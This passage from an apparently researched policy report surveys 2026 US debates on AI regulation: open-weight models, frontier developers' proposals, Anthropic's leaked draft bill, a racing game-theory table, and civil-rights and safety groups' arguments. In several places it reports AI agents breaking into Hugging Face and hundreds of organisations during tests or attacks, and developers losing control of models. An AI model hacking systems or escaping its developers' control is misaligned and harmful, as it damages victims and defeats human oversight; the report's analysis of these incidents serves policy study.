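Suppliers and investors are closer on policy than their language suggests, since both oppose compulsory audits and want preemption. They differ more clearly on training data. IBM said it could accept a rule requiring disclosure of the datasets used to train a model. a16z's roadmap proposes an "AI model facts" label giving the developer's name, the release date, the period the training data cover, the intended uses, the languages and the licence. The label would not include safety test results or the names of the datasets, which copyright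 holders would most like to see. Less powerful models would not need a label.

### Open weights

Suppliers and investors took a shared position on open-weight models in a joint letter published on 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). An early copy had 25 signatories, including a16z, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The list later grew to about 270 and included OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

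On economics, the signatories argue that a startup or university can adapt an open model without training one from scratch or paying frontier prices. Customers can also run the model on their own computers, so a single provider cannot lock them in. On safety, the signatories argue that outsiders can examine an open model, find its flaws and develop safeguards. They add that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

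The year before, IBM had given the example of "self-destructing models", a technique developed by researchers with access to open weights and intended to make a model harder to adapt for harmful purposes. IBM also cited a 2024 report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, advised the government not to restrict open weights but to monitor the risks and be ready to act on them. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, also supported openness, telling the White House that restricting open models "would not improve public safety".

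The main reply is that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and the signatories concede that developers cannot control released weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block an abusive customer, repair a flaw or withdraw the model. If the weights are public, anyone can train the safeguards away and keep that version forever.

This also weakens the signatories' comparison with open-source software. Public scrutiny makes software safer because users install the fix when somebody finds a flaw. But when somebody finds that an open model is good at attacking computers, attackers have no reason to install a fix.

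One recent case meets the signatories' own standard of demonstrated harm. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes how one operator directed a few hundred AI agents at print-management software on the last day of August. Using a cheap open-weight model, the agents broke into 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The case does not prove that the attack depended on open weights, since closed models can also write attack code. A closed provider could have cut the operator off, but a new American restriction would not have erased copies already downloaded. a16z, which signed the July letter, published this account in its newsletter.

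In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees raised a different objection, about Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) covers their report. The chairs found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. One of their examples was DoorDash, a signatory of the July letter. They called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

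The chairs also want the United States to build up its own open models, and their report supports the industry's claim that open models save businesses money. The chairs and the industry disagree over the ban. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had written in August that he did not consider restricting foreign open models "an effective solution". He asked the government to remove hurdles for American ones.

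### After the summer of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face was one of several that summer. CNN reported a similar incident involving a Meta model in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). These incidents did not persuade Meta or a16z to support binding rules on how developers build models.

Meta moved further towards openness. In *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, Nolan (2026) reports that on 10 August the company released a family of small open models and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Meta had mixed open and closed releases over the previous year, and Nolan suggests that it was trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Meta signed the White House accord in September and Microsoft signed the Paris Call in November, but both texts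 were voluntary and compatible with what the two companies had wanted in 2025.

a16z changed its advice to companies more than its advice to governments. In a message to the firms it invests in, de la Garza and Lackey (2026), in *Patch or Die*, suggested that they consider doubling the share of technology spending that goes to security, which is about 10% at an average large company. They also suggested delaying new products until engineers had fixed every known vulnerability. This is striking advice from investors who had argued that startups can't afford delay, though a delay that a company chooses is different from one that the law imposes.

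In November a16z published a plan for defending American infrastructure, written by Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official. According to EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz proposes AI cyber defense for critical US operators* (2026), the heads of power companies, banks, hospitals and similar organisations would have to disconnect their control systems from the open internet and show that essential operations could run by hand for 72 hours. Company boards would vouch for progress, regulators would accept those assurances instead of duplicate audits, and the government would consider temporary protection from liability. The plan therefore puts most of the new duties on the organisations that attackers might target. AI laboratories would help build software replicas of physical equipment so that engineers could test repairs on them.

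## The case frontier developers make for limited federal rules

Frontier developers have moved further toward supporting regulation than investors have. In March 2025 most of them wanted a single light national policy instead of many state policies. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were asking Congress for mandatory testing, the heads of Google DeepMind and xAI had endorsed a slowdown in general terms, and Meta's position had hardly changed. But even OpenAI and Anthropic want a limited law aimed at severe risks from the most capable models.

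### What they asked for in 2025

OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan proposed that developers cooperate voluntarily with federal agencies in exchange for federal preemption of state AI laws. OpenAI argued that hundreds of state bills would slow American companies while Chinese competitors caught up. Google and Meta also asked for preemption.

Anthropic wanted the government to get better at testing models for national security risks, and to require the tests if evidence of such risks appeared. xAI said little in public, but in 2024 Musk had backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

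Anthropic's view of SB 1047 was mixed. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company asking legislators to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Anthropic's position was then close to a16z's view that the law should punish harm after it happens.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defended this caution. He argued that nobody knew in 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have required the wrong precautions. He said Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety rules, where requirements that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks are left out.

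Anthropic therefore spent 2025 asking for transparency rules that would require developers to publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. When Congress considered a ten-year freeze on state AI rules, Amodei argued for federal transparency rules instead, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* recounts. The company then endorsed SB 53. In January 2026, Amodei was still calling transparency legislation "the right place to start" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

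### The turn to binding rules

Five months later Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough, because Mythos had shown that AI models were now "tools of global and national strategic consequence". He compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must approve before they carry passengers. Anthropic's proposal would require outside testing of models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. State rules would stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the proposal, according to Quartz (2026).

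OpenAI made a similar proposal in September, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the company's requests as testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting, and mandatory evaluations before a model's release. OpenAI wanted these duties to depend on what a model can do, whereas Anthropic's June proposal relied on compute.

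CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI also backed compulsory independent audits under the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced the bill in July. LawAI, a legal research institute, says Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, and the news about Mythos helped persuade Trahan.

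On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went beyond testing and called for slower progress. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that something like the Hugging Face break-in might happen again on a larger scale. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

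Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders confirm that they have. Training would not stop. He thought the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He considers current models worth studying, and thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

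His plan had three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment that day, while Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, praised the essay but did not make a similar commitment. Meanwhile, Senate negotiators were discussing a legal duty of care for developers, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

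*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) set out five principles for a federal law. Three of them (risk assessments, testing with audits, and embedded evaluators) extended Amodei's earlier proposals. The other two were a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a broader duty to pace development. Amodei also wrote that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states could exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

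### Anthropic's draft bill

A month before that essay appeared, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson saying the bill "represents the proposals" Anthropic had been advocating since June. The table compares the draft with those proposals.

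| Question | Anthropic's position in June 2026 | The draft Politico published in October |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models? | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private evaluators that register with the Commerce Department; developers may pay them |
| Do evaluators need a licence? | Private ones would need authorisation and would apply set standards | No; they certify themselves |
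| What justifies blocking a model? | "Unacceptable risks" in any of four areas, in light of an outside assessment | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
| Who makes the decision? | The government, with protections against favouritism | A federal court, after Commerce petitions it |
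| Which state laws fall? | None, unless the federal law is at least as rigorous as Anthropic's proposal | Laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 |

An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The developer could not make payment depend on the result. But it could hire a different evaluator the next year, and because evaluators would need no licence and share no common standards, it could look for the least demanding one. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, but those accountants need a licence and follow standards that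 their clients do not choose. The FRONTIER Act would license AI evaluators in a similar way.

To block a model, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case to the court, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to either of them, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", objected that it does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This omission may matter less than it seems, since a judge could reach that stage only after hearing evidence that many people might die. The word "imminent" is probably the bigger obstacle. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worried about what a stronger group of agents might do 6 to 12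 months later, and a judge could easily find that risk foreseeable but not imminent.

Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic's draft would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting by frontier developers, but leave laws on child safety and civil rights in place. FRONTIER would preempt largely the same laws, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that courts would probably find it harder to restrict a dangerous model than they do now.

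The draft gives Commerce no power to set standards later for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules if the technology changed. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, said that a law which removes state protections should at least create federal rules that can develop over time. This objection is hard to answer because Amodei himself had complained in June that AI can change radically in the years Congress takes to act.

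Hashim, who edits the AI policy publication Transformer, does credit the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, automated AI research and models that escape containment.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the public reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see how the June framework might look as a bill, and that the draft left out things the company would like to become law. He promised to rewrite the preemption language so that states could keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He noted that some members of Congress would not pass a law that put no limits on regulation.

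Cimino argued that the power to block a model is substantial and open to abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful standard. He compared the procedure to emergency action against dangerous workplaces. Anthropic has reason to worry about abuse, since the June export controls took two of its models off the market without a court hearing. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepted that officials might misuse the power but thought the comparison failed because some AI accidents might be irreversible. He wanted the government to be able to withdraw a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards.

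Cimino also said that the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people came straight from California law. They did, but SB 53 uses them to define the catastrophic risks that developers must assess and write about. A high threshold does less damage in a disclosure rule than in a rule about when the government may stop a model. Cimino agreed that it was probably time to revisit the thresholds.

In December Amodei acknowledged mistakes. He said that he had not read the text and that his staff had gone beyond their task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). His November principles are much closer to the June proposals than to the draft. Still, Anthropic's negotiators had offered Congress weaker evaluators and a weaker blocking power than Amodei was requesting in public.

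### Why a company might not slow down alone

Developers who say that AI is dangerous have to explain why they keep building it. They usually answer that a company that stopped would lose its place to a less careful one. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cites Anthropic's statement that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society the wider deliberation it needs.

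An invented example illustrates the argument. Two companies share a market worth 12 units. If they develop AI at the same speed, each earns 6. If one races while the other slows down, the racer earns 10 and the slower company 2. Racing also makes a serious accident more likely, and an accident would hurt both companies. The table shows one company's earnings minus its expected loss from an accident, under three assumptions about the size of that loss.

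| Expected accident loss to each company | Both slow | It races alone | It slows alone | Both race | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for every company that races | 6 | 7 | −1 | 0 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 5 if anyone races | 6 | 5 | −3 | 1 | Do what the rival does |
| 5 for every company that races | 6 | 5 | −3 | −4 | Slow, whatever the rival does |

The first row shows the developers' argument. If its rival slows, a company earns 7 by racing and 6 by slowing. If its rival races, it earns 0 by racing and −1 by slowing. Both companies therefore race and earn 0, although both would earn 6 if they slowed together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A fine of 2 on racing would solve it, because racing would earn 5 against a slow rival and −2 against a racing one, less than slowing earns in either case. A company can therefore sincerely want a law that restricts it, as long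 as the law also restricts its rival.

But the result depends on the numbers. In the second row, one company racing is enough to create all of the danger. Each company would slow down if it could be sure the other would too, so they need a way to check on each other more than they need a fine. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help them do that, and Altman's quick promise to match them suggests that some safety measures fit the second row.

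In the third row, the company should slow down even if its rival doesn't. A developer that says it cannot slow down alone is therefore assuming that its own expected loss from the extra danger is smaller than the business it would give up. That may be true, but it is awkward for anyone who also says the technology could kill enormous numbers of people. The table also leaves out losses to the public, which are a reason for regulation whichever row is right.

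The example also assumes that a company gets no reward for being careful, which Amodei disputes. In his November essay he describes a "race to the top", in which job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice and other companies then copy it. If this effect is as strong as he says, a company that slows down alone loses less than the table suggests. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model shows that one company can slow down at least a little.

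Real competition involves more than two companies, including Chinese ones that an American fine would not reach. Amodei therefore combines pacing with export controls on chips, which are meant to preserve a lead large enough to allow time for caution. American companies also cannot safely agree among themselves to slow down. Lau and colleagues report that four paying subscribers to AI chatbots filed a proposed class action within days of the September essay, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The lawsuit supports Amodei's claim that some kinds of coordination need the government's help.

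The argument is a good reason for rules that bind every frontier developer, but not for the limits that developers want on those rules, such as a narrow power to block models or the preemption of state law.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics have accused the developers, especially Anthropic, of using safety arguments to protect their business. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A month later Yann LeCun claimed that people who wanted regulatory capture were using dubious studies to frighten politicians into regulating open models out of existence. In 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of copying its models' abilities by querying them on a huge scale. Some researchers dismissed the accusation as an attempt to get Chinese open-weight models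 banned.

The safety advocates who attacked the October draft suspect that Anthropic wants weak rules that would shield it from strict ones, whereas Sacks and LeCun think it wants strict rules that would crush its competitors. One law could have both effects, but each accusation needs its own evidence.

SB 53 is poor evidence for Sacks's claim that Anthropic was trying to hurt startups and smaller companies, because Anthropic's endorsement praised the bill's exemptions for them. The endorsement isn't strong evidence of Anthropic's sincerity either. Anthropic noted that the bill would formalise practices that it and several other developers already followed, so the company gave up little by supporting it.

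Self-interest and sincere concern often lead a company to ask for the same thing, so they are easier to tell apart when they would lead to different requests. A sincere company should sometimes support a rule that costs it more than it costs its rivals, keep its position when its place in the market changes, and ask for the same things in private as in public. A purely self-interested company would have no reason to do any of this unless it expected to gain.

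Meta's requests for freedom to release open models and run its platforms have consistently suited its business interests. In 2025 it set up political committees to support state candidates who favour light AI rules. Its record contains no request that would clearly disadvantage it, though this doesn't show that its arguments for openness are wrong.

Google has taken few actions that its statements can be checked against. Hassabis endorsed slower development in September, but Google made no matching commitment and did not join OpenAI and Anthropic in signing the Paris Call in November. Google's most specific request is to shift liability for misuse to deployers, which would save it money.

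Musk's support for SB 1047 is better evidence of concern, because the bill would have applied to xAI. But he has acted less consistently, signing an open letter in March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause in training the strongest models and launching xAI the same year. xAI's lawsuit against Colorado is weak evidence either way, because the law it challenges does not concern catastrophic risk.

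OpenAI has changed its position most often. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license powerful models. The company opposed SB 1047 in 2024, asked for voluntary cooperation in 2025 and asked for compulsory rules in 2026. The latest change may be a sincere response to the Hugging Face break-in, but it also came when OpenAI was facing lawsuits and needed to repair its reputation. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives, to keep releases on schedule, had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing. The FRONTIER Act would also give OpenAI much of the preemption it wanted in 2025.

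Anthropic's record provides the strongest evidence on both sides. Amodei was already asking the Senate for regulation in July 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead, so Anthropic cannot have started asking in order to protect a lead. The company also opposed the 2025 freeze on state laws when its main competitors wanted preemption, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safeguards. But in 2024 it resisted enforcement before harm occurs, and in 2025 one of its co-founders criticised New York's RAISE bill as too broad and unclear. Amodei now lists RAISE among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass.

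Anthropic's circumstances have also changed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the AI race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserved the companies' relative positions would suit the leader. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* had made a similar point about the June proposals, which appeared while Anthropic was fighting in court against the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it as a supply chain risk.

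The October draft is the most revealing document, because Anthropic did not write it for the public. It contains little that would hurt startups or open models more than Anthropic, so it does not support Sacks or LeCun. It fits the safety advocates' suspicion much better. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thought Anthropic feared officials enforcing rules against it more than it feared officials being unable to enforce them against everyone. Anthropic had reason for that fear after the June export controls, and it could also be sincerely worried about AI. But the resulting bill protected the company from the government more carefully than it protected the public from a dangerous model.

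## The case for binding rules from safety, rights, labour and consumer groups

Most campaign groups that want binding AI rules would go further than OpenAI or Anthropic, and few trust the companies to write those rules. Safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Encode AI and ControlAI mainly fear an irreversible disaster. Rights, labour and consumer groups mainly want to stop harm that AI systems already do to tenants, workers, patients and children. In 2023 many people who worried about present harm saw the safety groups as a distraction, but by 2026 the two kinds of groups were signing each other's letters.

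### The case from catastrophic risk

Safety groups rely heavily on what AI developers themselves say. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, one reason he gave was that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). No regulator would let an airline decide when a new aircraft was ready to fly if the airline's own engineers gave warnings like these.

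The warnings are good evidence of what insiders believe, but weaker evidence that they are right. An executive may gain from making a product sound powerful, though a researcher who resigns has less to gain. Campaigners often cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace the figure to a 2018 paper, published well before ChatGPT was released. The 5% is an informed guess, because the respondents had no past cases from which to calculate a risk.

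The break-ins of summer 2026 gave the safety groups more concrete examples to cite. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), issued on 3 September, state lawmakers called the incidents a "warning shot" and argued that essential systems are at risk if researchers cannot reliably stop models from going rogue. Developers did lose control of models in these incidents, but the damage was limited, and people can reasonably disagree about how much can be inferred from small failures about large ones.

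Safety groups want rules that apply before release because they doubt that lawsuits could prevent a very large accident. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would cost the public $5 trillion. The expected cost to the public is $50 billion. But the company cannot pay more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $5 billion, and the threat of lawsuits gives it no reason to spend more than that on prevention. If the accident killed most people, nobody would be left to sue. This is a strong reply to investors who want the law to apply only after harm occurs, and it holds even if an accident is unlikely.

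*Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people discuss risk in public, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to investigate, but it does not settle which precautions are worth taking, since a large enough imagined disaster could justify almost any rule, including one that does nothing about the disaster.

### The case from present harm

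Rights groups can point to people automated systems have already hurt. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 American organisations, gives examples in its *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026). AI systems have recommended that landlords turn away qualified Black and Latino renters and have wrongly cut off public benefits for people with disabilities.

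The letter explains how this can happen without anyone intending it. A hiring tool trained on a company's past choices may rate applicants as qualified only if they resemble the company's earlier hires, who were mostly white. A policing tool sends officers to a neighbourhood, the officers record more crime because they are there, and the tool then sends more officers.

Rights groups care a great deal about disparate impact liability because nobody intends these results. It lets people challenge a practice that falls unjustifiably hard on a protected group without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. The Leadership Conference says that the Trump administration is trying to eliminate it, and wants Congress to write it into law for both developers and users of AI systems. Losing it would weaken Andreessen Horowitz's argument that civil rights law already covers a lender whose model rejects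 applicants because of their race, since a model has no motive for a rejected applicant to prove.

The coalition also wants compulsory bias audits by outsiders, limits on the data that companies collect and keep, and a right for individuals to sue. The Lawyers' Committee (2026), a civil rights legal group, told the Federal Trade Commission that bias is itself a source of inaccurate outputs, while critics of anti-bias rules say the rules make AI less truthful.

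Much of the best evidence concerns systems older and much simpler than frontier models. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that marked women down. A year later Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that an algorithm used by hospitals underrated how sick Black patients were, because it predicted spending on care and hospitals had spent less on them. These cases strongly support rules on hiring and medical software, but they don't by themselves justify rules on OpenAI or Google. Evidence of similar harms from more advanced models may be emerging, however. Researchers at the National Fair Housing Alliance found that leading commercial language models steered Black homebuyers towards areas with fewer economic opportunities.

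These groups also worry about surveillance, especially when the government is buying the AI. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Civil rights standards are mandatory in a federal AI policy* (2026) describes a response, joined by the ACLU and the Leadership Conference, to draft terms for federal AI contracts. The draft would require AI tools to be available for "any lawful government purpose". The groups called this dangerously broad and asked for a list of prohibited uses.

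Unions argue that AI strengthens employers, who already have more power than workers. *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), a letter the Economic Policy Institute organised with the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute and two other groups, says that employers have used algorithms for years in ways that harm workers and that AI is making the problem worse. The Leadership Conference cites a June 2026 report that AI had become the leading reason companies gave for cutting jobs. A company may blame AI rather than admit that sales are poor, so the report is better evidence of what employers say about layoffs than of what caused them.

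Harm to children has moved politicians more than any of these other concerns. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter from more than 130 signatories, cites chatbots that held sexualised conversations with children and pushed minors towards suicide. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle lawsuits over such cases. A settlement isn't a finding that the product caused a death, but there are identifiable families and records of the conversations, and legislators can grasp this evidence more quickly than that of any other group in the debate.

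Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, makes a broader argument about power. Branch (2025), testifying for it before a House committee, said the real question was whether AI would serve the public or a "narrow set of powerful corporate actors". On this view, an AI system that works as its maker intends may still need regulating, because the maker answers to nobody outside the company. Public Citizen therefore differs from a safety group that would be satisfied once a model reliably did what its developer wanted.

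### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Many researchers who study bias and labour shared this complaint. They argued that attention is limited and that technology companies would much rather discuss a hypothetical superintelligence than the discrimination their products cause now. They also argued that frightening predictions attract investors by making the products sound impressive.

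*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes this argument. It suggests that ChatGPT caused both the investment boom and the fear, so the fear need not have caused the boom. Even if fear did attract investors, that alone would not show that their money drew attention away from present harm. The paper accepts, however, that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from such harm.

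Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about attention in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated different risks. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group. The figures in brackets are p-values corrected for the many hypotheses tested. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 counts as unlikely to be chance.

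| What people rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happened, 1–10 | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

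Only the −0.42 result suggests distraction, and it narrowly misses the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The effect disappeared in the larger third experiment. People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. This is fairly good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about discrimination, at least not straight away.

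But the rights groups' complaint was mostly about institutions. A survey respondent can rate two risks highly without choosing between them, whereas a Senate committee has a fixed number of hearings and a foundation has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes the same distinction. It accepts the experiments as evidence against the idea that individuals get distracted, but says they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

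The bargaining in Congress is a better test, and it gives the rights groups' argument some support. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the largest developers would face audits twice a year and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and states could not regulate model development for three years. The Demand Progress letter called the ban on state laws the main part of the bill and the rest "wrapping". Its signatories feared that almost any rule about a model's behaviour, including one against discriminatory lending, could count as a rule on development. The draft did preserve civil rights and consumer law, along with state power over how people use AI. Still, a group that cares about lending could lose some protections in a deal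 over catastrophic risk, even if that risk had not distracted anyone from lending.

Legislators can also address both kinds of harm together. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* (2026) reports that frontier-model bills in at least four states, including Utah and Tennessee, covered both catastrophic risk and child safety. On the same day in October 2026, a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers and a leading Senate Democrat published a plan on catastrophic risk, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

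### Whether testing entrenches the largest firms

Rights groups also distrusted the safety agenda because the companies seemed to like it. OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. That year the Senate held nine closed "insight forums" on AI, and technology executives were prominent among the guests. Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic".

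Testing costs weigh most on small firms, but most recent American proposals exempt them. The Great American AI Act was aimed at companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Field reports in *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill* that more than 150 parents called the RAISE Act's duties "minimalist guardrails".

Even with exemptions, developers can influence regulators. Regulators need experts to tell them what a good test is, and the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. If officials adopt the tests that developers already run, the developers pass easily and gain a government certificate to show customers and courts. Safety groups reply that the government should therefore write the standards and have independent evaluators apply them. They are right that self-regulation would be worse, but a government whose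 testing experts come from the industry, and may return to it, will find it hard to stay independent.

The groups also haven't agreed on how many frontier companies there should be. Regulators can watch four companies more easily than forty, which suits safety groups. Critics of corporate power would prefer more competition, although that could also make companies race harder to develop AI.

### Whether some development should stop

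ControlAI and PauseAI think no test is good enough for the most advanced systems and want governments to ban those systems. FLI has also campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their best argument is that a sufficiently capable model might do damage before evaluators finish testing it. Rules that require testing before release are based on the assumption that a model is harmless until release, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test.

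A ban on superintelligence needs a threshold that developers can recognise before they cross it, but there is no agreed measure of superintelligence, and developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. A compute limit would be clearer, but compute is only loosely related to danger. An American ban would not bind Chinese developers, so supporters need either an international agreement or to accept that the danger may come from elsewhere.

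Rights and labour groups are more willing to stop particular uses of AI than a whole class of models. The National Fair Housing Alliance and the ACLU, for example, requested a list of prohibited uses. AI Now has promoted ways to stop the expansion of data centres, according to AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026). That could also slow frontier training, though residents who oppose a data centre are often concerned about electricity and water. In its July letter, the Leadership Conference instead asks for worker training and "pathways into the jobs AI will create", which assumes that the industry will keep growing and that Black and Latino workers should get a share of it.

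### How the groups came together

The proposed freeze on state AI laws united these groups more than any argument about risk did. It threatened California's rules on frontier models, as well as state laws on chatbots for children, automated hiring and faked voices. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from a budget bill. When the proposal returned that November, more than 250 organisations, including unions and groups of parents, artists and environmentalists, signed a letter against it, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025).

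The groups also shared a well-funded opponent, Leading the Future, which favours federal preemption. It is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. In The Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026), child safety, disability rights and AI safety groups asked Democrats in Congress to reject its support. On the campaigners' side, FLI planned to spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign that ran in five states in early 2026.

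Some safety campaigners have concluded that extinction is a poor way to start a conversation. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* notes that town meetings about data centres have had to move outdoors to fit everyone in, while protests about AI safety stay small. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has changed its language too. In its *Head of US Policy on the White House AI legislative recommendations*, Michael Kleinman attacks the White House's plan to override state laws, citing damage to families. FLI has also put its name to demands about workers and children that it didn't need for a campaign about superintelligence, which weakens any charge of opportunism.

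The table shows which groups signed each of five joint texts in 2026. The entries for the March declaration come from an April list of signatories, so more groups may have signed since.

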